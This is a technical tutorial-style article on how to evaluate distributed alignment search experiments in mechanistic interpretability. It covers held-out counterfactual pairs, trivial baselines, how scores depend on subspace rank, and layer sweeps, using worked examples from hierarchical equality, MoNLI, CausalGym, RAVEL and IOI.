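# Evaluating Distributed Alignment Search Experiments: Held-Out Tests, Baselines and Controls

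## What a DAS experiment claims and what its score counts

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm internally. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's computations produce its outputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tried it on two small reasoning tasks. Researchers have since applied it to many language models.

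The claim in a DAS experiment is that a few directions at one place in the network hold the value of a variable in an algorithm, and that later layers use that value as the algorithm would. The score measures only how often, or how far, the network's output moves as the algorithm predicts when an experimenter overwrites those directions. Because training picked the directions to produce that effect, the score is hard to interpret without knowing how the search ran.

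### Hidden states, causal models and swaps

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which the next layer uses to compute its own. A language model has one hidden state for every token (a word or a piece of a word) at every layer. In BERT-base, an older language model used in one of the original DAS experiments, each hidden state has 768 numbers. A single number often has no meaning of its own. A concept may instead correspond to a direction, which is a weighted sum of many numbers, and several concepts can use the same numbers with different weights.

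The algorithm is a high-level causal model with a few named variables and a rule for computing each one. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of grammatical tasks, pairs the opening "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", with "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". A plausible causal model for this task has one intermediate variable, the grammatical number of the subject. The first noun sets the variable, and the variable determines the verb. Because every rule is explicit, anyone can overwrite the variable and work out the result. Setting it to "plural" makes the first opening continue with "are".

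An interchange intervention performs the same operation on the network. The experimenter runs the network on a source input (here the "authors" sentence) and records the hidden state at some site, meaning a layer and a token position. The experimenter then runs it on a base input (the "author" sentence), replaces part of the state at that site with the recorded value, and lets the remaining layers finish. The counterfactual label is the causal model's output after the matching swap. If the replaced part holds the subject's number, and later layers use it from there, "are" should now get a higher probability than "is". A probe, which is a classifier trained to read a concept from the hidden state, can show only that the information is present, while the swap also tests whether the information affects the output.

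### The procedure

Interchange interventions are older than DAS. Earlier experimenters swapped whole vectors or hand-picked groups of neurons, and had to try out many groupings. DAS replaces that trial and error with gradient descent over directions:

1. Choose a site and a rank k, the number of dimensions to swap.
2. Sample pairs of base and source inputs, and run the causal model with the variable swapped to get a counterfactual label for each pair.
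3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each hidden state at the site by an orthogonal matrix R. Such a matrix turns the space without stretching it, so each new coordinate is a weighted mix of the old ones.
4. Overwrite the first k new coordinates of the base state with those of the source state, rotate back to the network's own coordinates, and let the remaining layers run.
5. Compute the cross-entropy between the output and the counterfactual label, which is large when that label has a low probability, and adjust R to reduce it. The network's weights stay frozen throughout.

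Write $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the base and source states, and let the columns of $P$ be the k directions that R singles out. Steps 3 and 4 then amount to

$$h' = h_b + PP^{\top}(h_s - h_b),$$

that is, the base state plus whatever part of the difference between the two states lies inside the subspace. Step 5 minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p\,(y^*_i \mid b_i, s_i; P),$$

where $y^*_i$ is the counterfactual label of pair i and p is the output probability of the network after the swap. A causal model with several variables gets a separate block of coordinates for each, and one swap can then draw on several source inputs.

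*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), for example, uses rank 1 because its variables are binary. It trains for five epochs at every candidate layer and token position, then picks the best one. In standard DAS, the experimenter has to search for the rank by hand, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes. A variant called Boundless DAS learns the rank along with the rotation.

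### Two scores

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the counterfactual label:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(b_i, s_i) = y^*_i\right],$$

with $\hat{y}$ the most likely output after the swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, a general theory of such comparisons, point out a limiting case: when the base and source are the same input, IIA is simply the network's ordinary accuracy. A set of pairs in which the swap seldom matters therefore comes close to measuring whether the network can do the task at all.

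CausalGym uses the log odds ratio instead. With $y_b$ and $y_s$ for the correct answers to the base and source inputs, p for the untouched network and p′ for the network after the swap, it is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s \mid b, s)}{p'(y_b \mid b, s)}\right).$$

A log odds ratio of zero means the swap had no effect. Suppose the network gives "is" four times the probability of "are", and a swap reverses this to four to one for "are". The log odds ratio is log 16, about 2.8, and IIA counts a success. If the swap moves the odds to a hundred to one for "are", the ratio is 6.0, but IIA still counts one success. If the swap only reduces the odds to 1.1 to one for "is", the ratio is 1.3 and IIA counts a failure. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes IIA on tasks of this kind as a threshold on the same quantity, so IIA does not measure how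 far past the threshold a swap moves the odds.

The log odds ratio takes the source input's answer as the target, which suits tasks where one variable determines the output. But when the base and source inputs have the same answer, the formula gives zero whatever the swap does, and causal models with two variables often produce such pairs.

Both scores depend only on outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that IIA uses only the high-level algorithm's answer under the intervention. Researchers nonetheless tend to conclude from a high score that the model implements the algorithm. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* states that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented", and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that DAS analyses generally treat a well-trained mapping as sufficient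 evidence for the algorithm.

### A network with two units

How far apart the score and the conclusion can be is easiest to see in a network small enough to check by hand. Geiger and colleagues explain DAS with one that computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q, with 1 for True and 0 for False. The causal model copies p into one variable and q into another, then combines them. The network has two hidden units and a threshold:

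$$h_1 = p\cos 20^\circ - q\sin 20^\circ,\qquad h_2 = p\sin 20^\circ + q\cos 20^\circ,\qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

The network outputs True when o is above zero. For the inputs [0,0], [0,1], [1,0] and [1,1], o is −1.80, −1.20, −0.52 and 0.08, so the network is correct on all four.

We can test whether the first unit holds p by using [0,1] as the base and [1,1] as the source. Swapping p in the causal model gives True AND True, which is True. Swapping $h_1$ in the network combines 0.60 from the source with 0.94 from the base, which makes o −0.26, or False. The outputs differ, and one counterexample is enough to refute an exact match between the causal model and the network in these coordinates.

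But this is the only one of the sixteen possible base-source pairs that fails. Swapping the raw first unit matches the causal model on the other 15, an IIA of 0.94. The counterfactual label is False on twelve of the sixteen pairs, so always answering False scores 0.75 without looking at the network. Swapping nothing also scores 0.75. A reader who saw only the 0.94 would probably conclude that $h_1$ is p with a little noise.

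Rotating the hidden state by −20 degrees undoes the weights, so the first new coordinate equals p and the second equals q. Replacing the base's first new coordinate with the source's and rotating back produces the state the network would have had for the source's p and the base's q, so all sixteen pairs match.

The choice of pairs moves these figures a good deal, as a recount on two other mixtures shows.

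| Procedure | All 16 pairs | True and False labels weighted equally | The 4 pairs where the swap changes the causal model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer False | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Swap nothing | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Swap the raw first unit | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Swap the rotated coordinate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Swapping the same unit in the same way scores between 0.75 and 0.94, while a trivial baseline scores between 0.00 and 0.75. An IIA of 0.94 is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports a trivial baseline's score on the same pairs. More than one direction can also get a perfect score. Rotating the swapped direction three degrees either way from the correct one still matches all sixteen pairs, because the output only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

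### The two original test beds

The DAS paper applies the method to two networks, each trained on a different task, and later papers often reuse both tasks. In one of them, hierarchical equality, the input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is True when w = x and y = z are either both true or both false. For example, the answer is True for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and False for (A, B, C, C). Psychologists have long used the task to study relational reasoning in animals and children. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) applied it to the kind of network that the DAS paper later analysed. It represented each object as a random vector, so that no single input number stood for a colour or a shape. It tested networks on objects that never occurred in training, because any overlap would let a network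 succeed by memorising cases.

The DAS experiment uses a three-layer feed-forward network with 16 or 32 units per layer, which solves the task perfectly. The main hypothesis is that the network computes "w equals x" and "y equals z" as two intermediate values and then compares them. The task is a demanding test because the counterfactual label can differ from the answers to both inputs. For example, the base (A, B, C, C) and the source (D, D, E, F) both have the label False. Replacing the base's left-hand equality value with the source's makes both equality values True, so the label becomes True. Leaving the base unchanged or copying everything from the source would give False.

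Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI) is a dataset of 2,678 examples for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built it in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* by changing one noun in a sentence to a more general or more specific one. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Negation reverses the direction of entailment. Children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers, but children who are not holding flowers may still be holding other plants. In 1,202 of the examples, the changed word falls under a "not". A short program solves every case by finding the relation between the two words and reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

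Geiger, Richardson and Potts had already looked for that program in BERT by swapping whole vectors. They ran about seven million swaps at one location, and the largest set of examples on which BERT consistently behaved like the program contained 98 examples. The DAS experiment used another fine-tuned copy of BERT and tested for two variables, the presence of negation and the relation between the words. The search was limited to the hidden state of the special first token, which BERT uses for classification, because a rotation matrix covering all tokens would have been too large. On both test beds, the best setting reached an IIA of 1.00.

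### High scores without the variable

A score of 1.00 can still come from something other than the network's use of the variable, most plainly from memorisation of the training pairs. A k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional state has k(d − k) free parameters. In the equality network, where 8 of 16 dimensions are swapped, that gives 64 parameters for 640,000 training pairs, far too few to memorise them. On MoNLI, where 256 of 768 dimensions are swapped, it gives 131,072 parameters for the 10,000 training examples used with the causal model whose only variable is the word relation. That is more than enough for the rotation to fit individual pairs, and only a test on pairs not used in training can rule this out.

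Testing on new pairs does not remove the second problem, which is the size of the space that DAS searches. A large hidden layer contains so many directions that some combination of them may steer the output even where the network has no such mechanism. DAS can raise IIA above chance on a random network if the hidden layer is big enough. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen in a trained network. Their explanation uses two directions at right angles. The base and source states differ by δ along the first, but later layers ignore it. A change along the second would affect the output, but both states have the same value there. Swapping the whole state therefore has no effect through either direction. But the states do differ along the diagonal between the two, so swapping only along the diagonal adds δ/2 to the second direction.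 The output then changes as predicted, through a pathway that was dormant before the swap. Wu and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the original DAS paper, dispute that reading of the experiments, but the arithmetic holds for any pair of directions with those properties.

The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true score. An experimenter who tries 25 layers and four token positions has a hundred scores to choose from. If every true score were 0.50, and each estimate came from 100 independent pairs, the best of the hundred would average about 0.63. Trying several random seeds adds more scores to choose from, and the tables in the DAS paper report the best of three seeds. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) selects the best of three seeds on one set of pairs, then scores it unchanged on another.

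Another possibility is that the subspace holds a different variable that gives the same answers on the tested pairs. The relation between "taxi" and "car" follows from the two words, so a state that stored both words and left the comparison to later layers would pass a test for the relation. Geiger and colleagues found evidence of this in their own MoNLI result. When they searched again inside the subspace for word relation, it split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The equality network's representation of "w equals x" did not split in this way and appears to be what the hypothesis claimed.

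The cross-entropy training loss keeps falling as the probability of the counterfactual label approaches 1. Training therefore rewards a larger effect on the output long after the answer has flipped, even when the network is less certain on the source input itself. Sutter and colleagues saw rotations reach an IIA above the network's own accuracy on the task, and suspected that the rotation had partly learned the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, in a small language model given film reviews, intervening on one direction learned by DAS changed the log odds of the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did.

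## Held-out counterfactual pairs

The most basic check on a DAS score is to compute it on pairs held out from training. A subspace that fits only its training pairs should fail on these. A held-out score is stronger evidence when the new pairs differ more from the training pairs. Some experimenters only recombine inputs from the training pairs, while others change the names or the wording.

### What can be new in a test pair

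Indirect object identification (IOI) is a common test task for language models. In an example from Sutter and colleagues, two friends called Juana and Kristi find a mango at a bar, and the text breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". An experimenter using this task can hold out any of the following, listed roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| New in the test pairs | Example | What a subspace can still rely on |
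|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Two training sentences that never met as base and source | Both sentences |
| Input | Juana and Kristi find a kiwi at the school | The names and the wording |
| Names | Omar and Lucy find a mango at the bar | The wording |
| Template | The same two friends and the same gift, told in a differently built sentence | The names |
| Distribution | A scene from a novel in which one character hands another a letter | Little beyond the variable itself |

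### Why splitting pairs leaks inputs

Holding out only pairings is a weaker test than it looks, because the same inputs can appear in both the training and test sets. With 100 inputs, any of which can be the base or the source, there are 10,000 ordered pairs. A random split might put 8,000 in the training set and 2,000 in the test set. Each input belongs to 199 of the 10,000 pairs, so it appears on average in about 159 training pairs and 40 test pairs, and the chance that any input is missing from either set is negligible. Sampling fewer pairs hardly helps, since with 800 training pairs each input still serves as base or source 16 times on average.

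The 10,000 pairs contain only 100 different hidden states at a given site, and a subspace can memorise them. If each state has 768 numbers, the 100 states will normally be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Some direction will then give the states any 100 values, such as 1 for every input labelled True and 0 for the rest. This is possible even with random labels, and it leaves 668 dimensions of freedom in which to search for a version of the direction that changes the output. Swapping along such a direction could succeed on nearly all 10,000 pairs, including the 2,000 in the test set, even though the value of a 101st input along it would be meaningless.

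Splitting the inputs before forming pairs keeps test inputs out of training. With 80 inputs for training and 20 for testing, there are 6,400 training pairs, 400 test pairs and 3,200 mixed pairs that join a training input to a test input. The mixed pairs do not belong in the test set, but evaluating them separately can help explain failures. If swaps fail when only the source is a test input but succeed when only the base is, the subspace probably does not capture the variable in unfamiliar inputs. Because the 400 test pairs come from only 20 inputs, a margin of error that treats the pairs as independent will be too narrow.

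### How the main works split their data

The IIA figures in the original DAS paper, including the scores of 1.00 on both test beds, were measured on the pairs used to train the rotation, according to the captions of both results tables. Geiger and colleagues also built separate test sets, which they describe in the appendix. Hierarchical equality had 640,000 training pairs and 19,200 test pairs, while MoNLI had 10,000 or 24,000 training pairs and 1,000 or 1,920 test pairs.

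This probably makes little difference for the equality network, because the rotation has too few free parameters to memorise its pairs. The effect is less clear for MoNLI, where even the smallest subspace in the experiment, with 64 of 768 dimensions, has 45,056 free parameters for 10,000 training pairs. The whole dataset has only 2,678 examples, so if the pairs came straight from it, each example would appear about seven times on average in the training set. Geiger and colleagues do not specify whether the test pairs used different sentences.

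For each task in CausalGym, Arora and colleagues sampled 200 pairs and doubled them by swapping base and source, which gave 400 training examples. They made 100 test examples from 50 more pairs in the same way, redrawing whenever a sentence had already appeared in training. Testing on new sentences is worthwhile even at rank 1. In the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia (a family of language models), each hidden state has 512 numbers, so a single direction has 511 free parameters, more than the number of training examples. The test sentences still come from the same templates and word lists as the training sentences, so a subspace that worked only for those nouns and prepositions would pass the test.

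A held-out set also loses some of its value when an experimenter uses it to choose between results. Arora and colleagues tuned the learning rate on a separate development set, but they computed their overall score using the token position at each layer that did best on the test examples. A third set, used only for such choices, avoids the problem.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for separating the attributes of an entity inside a language model, such as the continent and the language of Paris. It has two alternative splits, each with 50% for training, 25% for development and 25% for testing. The Entity split holds out some of the cities, people or objects and uses the same prompt templates throughout. The Context split holds out some of the templates and uses the same entities throughout. In some pairs, the source input is a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the entity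 without asking about any attribute.

New templates can be an easier test than new entities, even though they look harder. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on states from layer 7 of the language model Llama 2 7B. The probes for a city's latitude were right on 100% of cases with new templates but only 18% with new cities. A probe that has memorized the latitudes of the training cities will do perfectly on any template that uses those cities. The probes for continent, which has only six possible values, reached 96% on new cities.

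A swap depends less than a probe on having seen the right answer in training, because it copies whatever value the source has. Its success rate can still differ widely between new templates and new entities. When Huang and colleagues swapped a DAS subspace for the birth country of Nobel laureates, the output changed as intended on 73% of pairs with new templates and 25% of pairs with new laureates. For the language of a city, the rates were 54% with new templates and 74% with new cities. Huang and colleagues picked the rank for each split by a score that also counted side effects, so these comparisons are not clean, but they are enough to show that neither split can replace the other.

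The Entity split also showed that the subspaces a multi-task variant of DAS found for a city's country in early layers failed on unseen cities. Swaps began to work fairly well only from layer 8. This is probably because the early layers represent which city the text names before the network has retrieved its country, so DAS would have to learn the cities one by one at that point.

### Names that the search has not met

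Sutter and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the type of split can change a conclusion. In their main IOI experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. The hypothesised variable was the order of the names. In an ABAB text, such as "Juana and Kristi … Juana gave it to", the answer is the second name, and in an ABBA text it is the first. Swapping the variable should therefore make the network switch to the other name. An intervention counted as a success when the right name scored higher than the wrong one, so guessing would give an IIA of 0.50.

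Sutter and colleagues trained each map for two passes over a million interventions and swapped half of the dimensions of the hidden state. Each map was either the orthogonal matrix of standard DAS or a reversible neural network, which can also transform the space non-linearly. With shared names, the non-linear map reached an IIA of 1.00 even on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

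In an additional experiment, they gave the training and test sets entirely different names and intervened at layer 12 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. On the randomly initialised network, neither the linear nor the non-linear map produced an alignment any longer. On the fully trained network, the non-linear map still aligned perfectly, and the linear map's IIA remained "reasonably high". In their discussion section, they describe the result more broadly, as a failure of the learned map to generalise to new names, but the detailed results show this failure only in the untrained network.

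Sutter and colleagues infer that the high score on the random network may depend on the overlap in names. This is plausible because a network with random weights still turns different texts into different hidden states, which therefore retain some information about the names and their order. A flexible map can learn how the familiar names appear in those states and which changes make the network favour each name, but it has no chance to learn this for a new name. A trained network may represent the order in a way that does not depend on who the people are, and a map that uses this representation would also work for new names.

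This result comes from one task, one model and one layer, so it does not show how often new names would change a conclusion. New names also matter more for flexible maps than for standard DAS. Even with shared names, the linear map scored close to perfect only on the fully trained network.

None of these experiments tested the subspace on another distribution. Such a test would matter for using a subspace found on templates to monitor or steer a model in ordinary text. If the subspace failed there, it may have depended on the template, or the network may compute the variable at a different site in the new text. Training a fresh subspace on the new text would help tell these apart. If the fresh one works at the original site and the old one does not, the old one was probably fitted too closely to its template.

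### Which pairs enter the average

The score also depends on which pairs the experimenter leaves out. Experimenters often keep only inputs that the network already answers correctly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* does this to separate failures of the interpretation from mistakes on the task. This is reasonable because a network that gets the base input wrong may fail to produce the counterfactual label even when the swap has transferred the variable.

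Filtering can change the score substantially. For example, if the network answers both inputs correctly in 810 of 1,000 pairs, and the swap works on 770 of those and 60 of the other 190, IIA is 0.95 after filtering and 0.83 before. The filtered score covers only 81% of the pairs. Filtering will also leave different pairs for networks with different accuracies, and for an untrained network it may leave hardly any, or a more or less random selection. Comparing filtered scores between networks therefore mixes differences in the subspace with differences in the test set.

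To filter RAVEL for Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates with the highest accuracy, which left 800 of 3,552 cities and 2,800 of 6,828 entities overall. Average accuracy on what remained was between 94% and 97%, depending on the type of entity. The benchmark's results for this model therefore concern the entities on which it is most accurate, and a subspace for a city's country might do worse on small towns. Sutter and colleagues instead leave the pairs unfiltered and report the network's ordinary accuracy next to IIA.

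The other choice is how to balance the labels. Geiger and colleagues used equal numbers of True and False labels in the equality data, so always giving the same answer scores 0.50. But a balanced set can still consist mostly of pairs in which the swap does not change the correct answer.

Controlling how often the swap changes the answer is more informative. For a task built on the distributive law of logic, Sutter and colleagues sampled pairs so that the counterfactual label differed from the base input's answer half of the time. An intervention that does nothing then scores 0.50. In CausalGym, the two inputs always call for different words, so doing nothing earns no credit. But the target is always the source input's answer, so an intervention that replaced all of the base input's information with the source input's would get full marks. An IIA of 0.90 would mean something different on each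 of these sets, so a paper needs to report both the score and the share of pairs whose answer changes.

### What an average leaves out

An average IIA doesn't show which pairs fail, even on a well-chosen test set. *Bucketing the Good Apples* proposes grouping inputs to find out. Two inputs count as interchangeable if the swap gives the predicted answer in both directions. The method looks for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the possible pairs are interchangeable, then trains a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

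The paper's worked example is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute (a AND b) OR c, where a, b and c are each the result of comparing two input tokens. The model is right 99.7% of the time. A DAS search for the final answer at an intermediate token position in layer 7 gives an IIA of about 0.78, which is well above chance but hard to interpret. Splitting the inputs by whether a AND b is true explains the score. Swaps mostly work within each group and often fail between them. When a AND b is false, the answer is just c.

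A subspace holding only c would produce roughly this pattern. If a, b and c are independent and each is true half of the time, such a subspace would score 1.00 within either group, 0.50 across groups and 0.81 overall. A good representation of a different variable therefore explains the 0.78 better than a noisy representation of the answer does. When *Bucketing the Good Apples* treats "a AND b" as a separate variable and searches again, DAS finds a nearly perfect site for it. Repeating the procedure on a weaker, earlier site for that variable also reveals the variable a.

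The method selects inputs because swaps between them succeed, so a high IIA within the selected group follows from the selection. In the group where a AND b is true, the answer is always true, so leaving the model unchanged would also score 1.00. Better evidence comes from inputs that were not used to form the groups. Two classifiers, one given the truth values of a, b and c and the other given features from inside the model, could both predict the group of unseen inputs, and they largely agreed. They could not have done this if the grouping reflected only chance successes.

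### Subspaces that also steer new inputs

A good score on new inputs rules out memorisation of particular pairs or sentences, and a good score on new names rules out a lookup table of names. Neither shows that the network used the subspace before the experimenter intervened. The swap may work through a dormant pathway, as in the two-direction example of Makelov and colleagues. If the variable shifts the hidden state in the same way in every input, such a swap will work as well on a new sentence as on a training sentence, even though the network may never have used that regularity.

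Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map scored above 0.80 on held-out hierarchical equality inputs in a network with random weights, which could not have learned a mechanism for the task. The objects in that task were vectors drawn from a continuous range, so the test inputs were almost entirely new. The map had failed on new names in the random language model, but here it still worked on new objects.

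Standard DAS at rank 1 has a similar problem on trained networks that perform badly. The smallest Pythia model in CausalGym chooses the right word less than 60% of the time on 15 of the 29 tasks (chance is 50%). On sentences outside the training set, Arora and colleagues' DAS interventions still moved the log odds by an average of 3.6 on those 15 tasks, compared with 4.3 on the tasks the model does better. Neither memorised sentences nor the model's skill at the task can explain an effect of that size.

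## Sweeps over subspace rank, layer and random seed

A held-out score describes one subspace, trained with a particular rank, site and random seed. Experimenters usually try many combinations of these settings and publish only some of the scores. A full sweep can show where the network represents a variable and in how few dimensions. The best score depends partly on how many combinations the experimenter tried.

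### What the rank controls

The rank k determines how much of the source state a swap copies and how much freedom the search has. Writing down k directions in a D-dimensional state takes kD numbers, but k² of them only specify which basis describes the subspace, so the search has k(D − k) free parameters. For BERT's 768 dimensions, the count is as follows.

| Rank | Free parameters | Share of the state copied |
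|---|---|---|
| 1 | 767 | 0.1% |
| 64 | 45,056 | 8% |
| 128 | 81,920 | 17% |
| 256 | 131,072 | 33% |
| 384 | 147,456 | 50% |
| 767 | 767 | 99.9% |
| 768 | 0 | 100% |

For a single MoNLI variable, there are 13 training examples per parameter at rank 1 and 13 parameters per training example at rank 256. With two variables of rank 256 each, the search has 196,608 parameters for 24,000 examples, because the second subspace can lie anywhere in the 512 dimensions that the first leaves free.

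The count falls again once the rank passes half the state's dimensions, because choosing 767 dimensions to copy is the same as choosing one to leave unchanged. At full rank (D = 768), the intervention is whole-state patching, which copies the entire state and leaves nothing to learn. Rank 0 leaves the base state unchanged. An experimenter can therefore compute both ends of a rank curve without training.

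A larger subspace can fit the training pairs worse than a smaller one, because a swap copies every dimension of its subspace, including any that must keep their base values for the output to be correct. In the two-unit AND network, copying one rotated coordinate matches the causal model on all 16 pairs, but copying both always gives the source's answer, which matches on only 12. An extra dimension is harmless if the training states do not differ along it, or if later layers do not use it. A state with hundreds of dimensions will often have many such directions, so the best attainable fit on training pairs may not fall until the subspace takes up much of the state. On held-out pairs the score can fall sooner, because the extra parameters may fit peculiarities of the training pairs.

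### The original sweeps

Geiger and colleagues varied the rank and the layer on both test beds. The table gives IIA for the two-variable hypotheses in the equality network with 16 units per layer and in BERT. Each value is the best training score from three seeds.

| Task and layers | Rank per variable | Earliest layer | Middle layer | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
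| | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| MoNLI (7, 9, 11) | 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| | 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| | 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

In the equality network, memorisation cannot explain the rise from 0.88 to 1.00 in layer 1, because the rotation has too few free parameters. But at rank 8 the two subspaces fill all 16 dimensions, so the perfect score shows that the layer divides into one half for each equality. It does not show that either equality needs only a few dimensions. The 0.97 at rank 2 is better evidence of a compact representation, because the two subspaces together use four of the 16 dimensions and those are almost enough.

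The MoNLI sweep starts at rank 64, although both variables are binary and could each fit in one direction. For the causal model whose only variable is the relation between the two words, IIA in layer 9 was 1.00 at all three ranks, so the sweep does not show how few dimensions are enough. Lower ranks would have been informative because the subspace for the relation held the identities of both words, which would probably have been hard to fit in a single direction.

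At layer 11, the score oddly fell from 0.92 to 0.86 between ranks 128 and 256. Overfitting cannot explain the fall, because these are training pairs. Either the optimiser settled on a poor solution, or the two subspaces, which now covered 512 of the 768 dimensions, included something from the base that the output depended on. More seeds could help distinguish these explanations, since a poor solution would probably not recur with every seed.

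### How to read a rank curve

If held-out IIA is high at rank 1 or 2 and stays level at higher ranks, a few directions are enough for the swap to work. Tanyel and Ayvaz found this pattern on tasks with two possible answers. They trained DAS at ranks from 1 to 64 on the last state before the output and measured effects on held-out pairs. In thirteen language models, the typical effect at the higher ranks was between 0.97 and 1.01 times the effect at rank 1. At every rank, the learned subspace contained most of the strongest single direction, and the other dimensions added little or nothing to the effect.

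A steady climb can be harmless if it occurs because the variable has many values. Suppose that n equally common contrasts, such as "Jessica" against "Andrew" or "Mary" against "John", each change the state along a separate axis. A swap along a unit direction with components $d_1, \dots, d_n$ transfers the fraction $d_i^2$ of contrast i. These fractions sum to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/n. At rank k, the average is at most k/n. The curve should then rise until the subspace covers all the axes, and level off.

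IOI with twenty names gave similar results. At rank 1, DAS changed the log odds only 0.15 to 0.23 times as much as replacing the whole input did, depending on the model. At rank 16, it changed them 1.13 to 1.60 times as much. An experimenter who tested only rank 1 might have concluded that the state held little information about the answer.

The more worrying explanation is that each extra dimension gives the search more room to fit its training pairs. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this room can be large. On their other tasks with more than two answers, they estimated the largest effect that any subspace could have on the test pairs. From rank 1 to rank 16, it grew by 0.36 to 1.74 times the effect of replacing the input. But the effect of the subspaces that DAS learned on the training pairs changed by only −0.02 to +0.02 on the test pairs. Improvement with rank on the training pairs is therefore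 poor evidence that the variable needs more dimensions, and the experimenter should plot the training and held-out curves together.

If the score keeps rising until the subspace is nearly the whole state, DAS has not separated the variable from the rest of the state's contents. Whether this can happen depends on the task. In CausalGym the target is always the source's answer, so copying the whole state may work well and the score can be high at full rank. In hierarchical equality, copying the whole state also replaces the right-hand equality. If that equality is true half the time, independently in base and source, the single-variable score must be 0.50 at full rank, however high it was at lower ranks.

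### Fixing the rank or learning it

CausalGym does not sweep over rank. It uses rank 1 because each task varies one binary feature, and Arora and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that networks represent such features linearly. Rank 1 also simplifies comparison with other methods, since a linear probe or a difference between class averages gives a single direction. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that subspaces with more dimensions remain untested.

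Fixing the rank in advance removes one way to pick a favourable result and keeps the parameter count low. The flat curves on two-answer tasks suggest that it barely lowers the score for features of this kind, at least in the last state before the output. But a low score could then mean either that the site lacks the variable or that the variable is there but spread over several directions.

The rank can also become part of the training, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, proposed with Boundless DAS. They point out that a complete sweep of a 1,024-dimensional state would need 1,024 searches, so experimenters test a handful of ranks and may miss the right one. Boundless DAS gives each variable a block of consecutive rotated coordinates and learns where the block begins and ends. For a block between the boundaries $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$, the share of coordinate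 i that comes from the source is

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_j}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1}-i}{\beta}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is a temperature. Suppose a block runs from 0 to 100. At β = 10, coordinate 90 takes 73% of its value from the source and coordinate 110 takes 27%. At β = 1 the shares are almost exactly 100% and 0%. The blurred edge at the start lets gradient descent move the boundary. Wu and colleagues lower the temperature during training and round every share to 0 or 1 for the evaluation.

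They applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The task was to judge whether a price lay between two bounds. A 4,096 × 4,096 rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, but most of this freedom only rearranges coordinates within a block or outside it. The count k(D − k) is at most about 4.2 million here.

Learning the rank does not entirely replace a sweep. The training objective that Wu and colleagues give is cross-entropy alone, with no term that favours small subspaces, so the learned rank reflects what helped fit the training pairs and may be larger than the variable needs. They also forced the blocks of different variables to have equal width. A paper that uses Boundless DAS should at least report the learned rank, and a few searches at smaller fixed ranks would show whether the score depends on the rank.

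### Layers and token positions

A sweep over sites is mainly useful for showing which token position works in each layer. Arora and colleagues argue that if a feature of the input affects the output, the information must be present at some position in every layer. When the target is the source's answer, some position in each layer should therefore work. One CausalGym task contrasts "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which can continue with "any", with the same sentence beginning with "The". From a map of DAS effects in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, Arora and colleagues infer that the network moves the negation to "that" in early layers, to the auxiliary verb in middle layers and to the main verb in later ones. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the map, the strongest effect stayed on the first word ("No" or "The") for about half of the model's 16 layers, so looking only at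 the best position in each layer would have missed the early move to "that".

An intermediate variable such as "w equals x" need not persist in this way. The network has to compute it first, and can discard it after combining it with the other equality. The scores of 1.00, 0.57 and 0.50 in successive layers of the equality network are consistent with this, but they come only from linear subspaces. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment, the linear map again did much worse in the last layer, while their non-linear map stayed close to perfect in all three. The variable may therefore have changed to a form that a linear subspace can't capture. Alternatively, the non-linear map may have been flexible enough to succeed without the variable, as it did in random networks.

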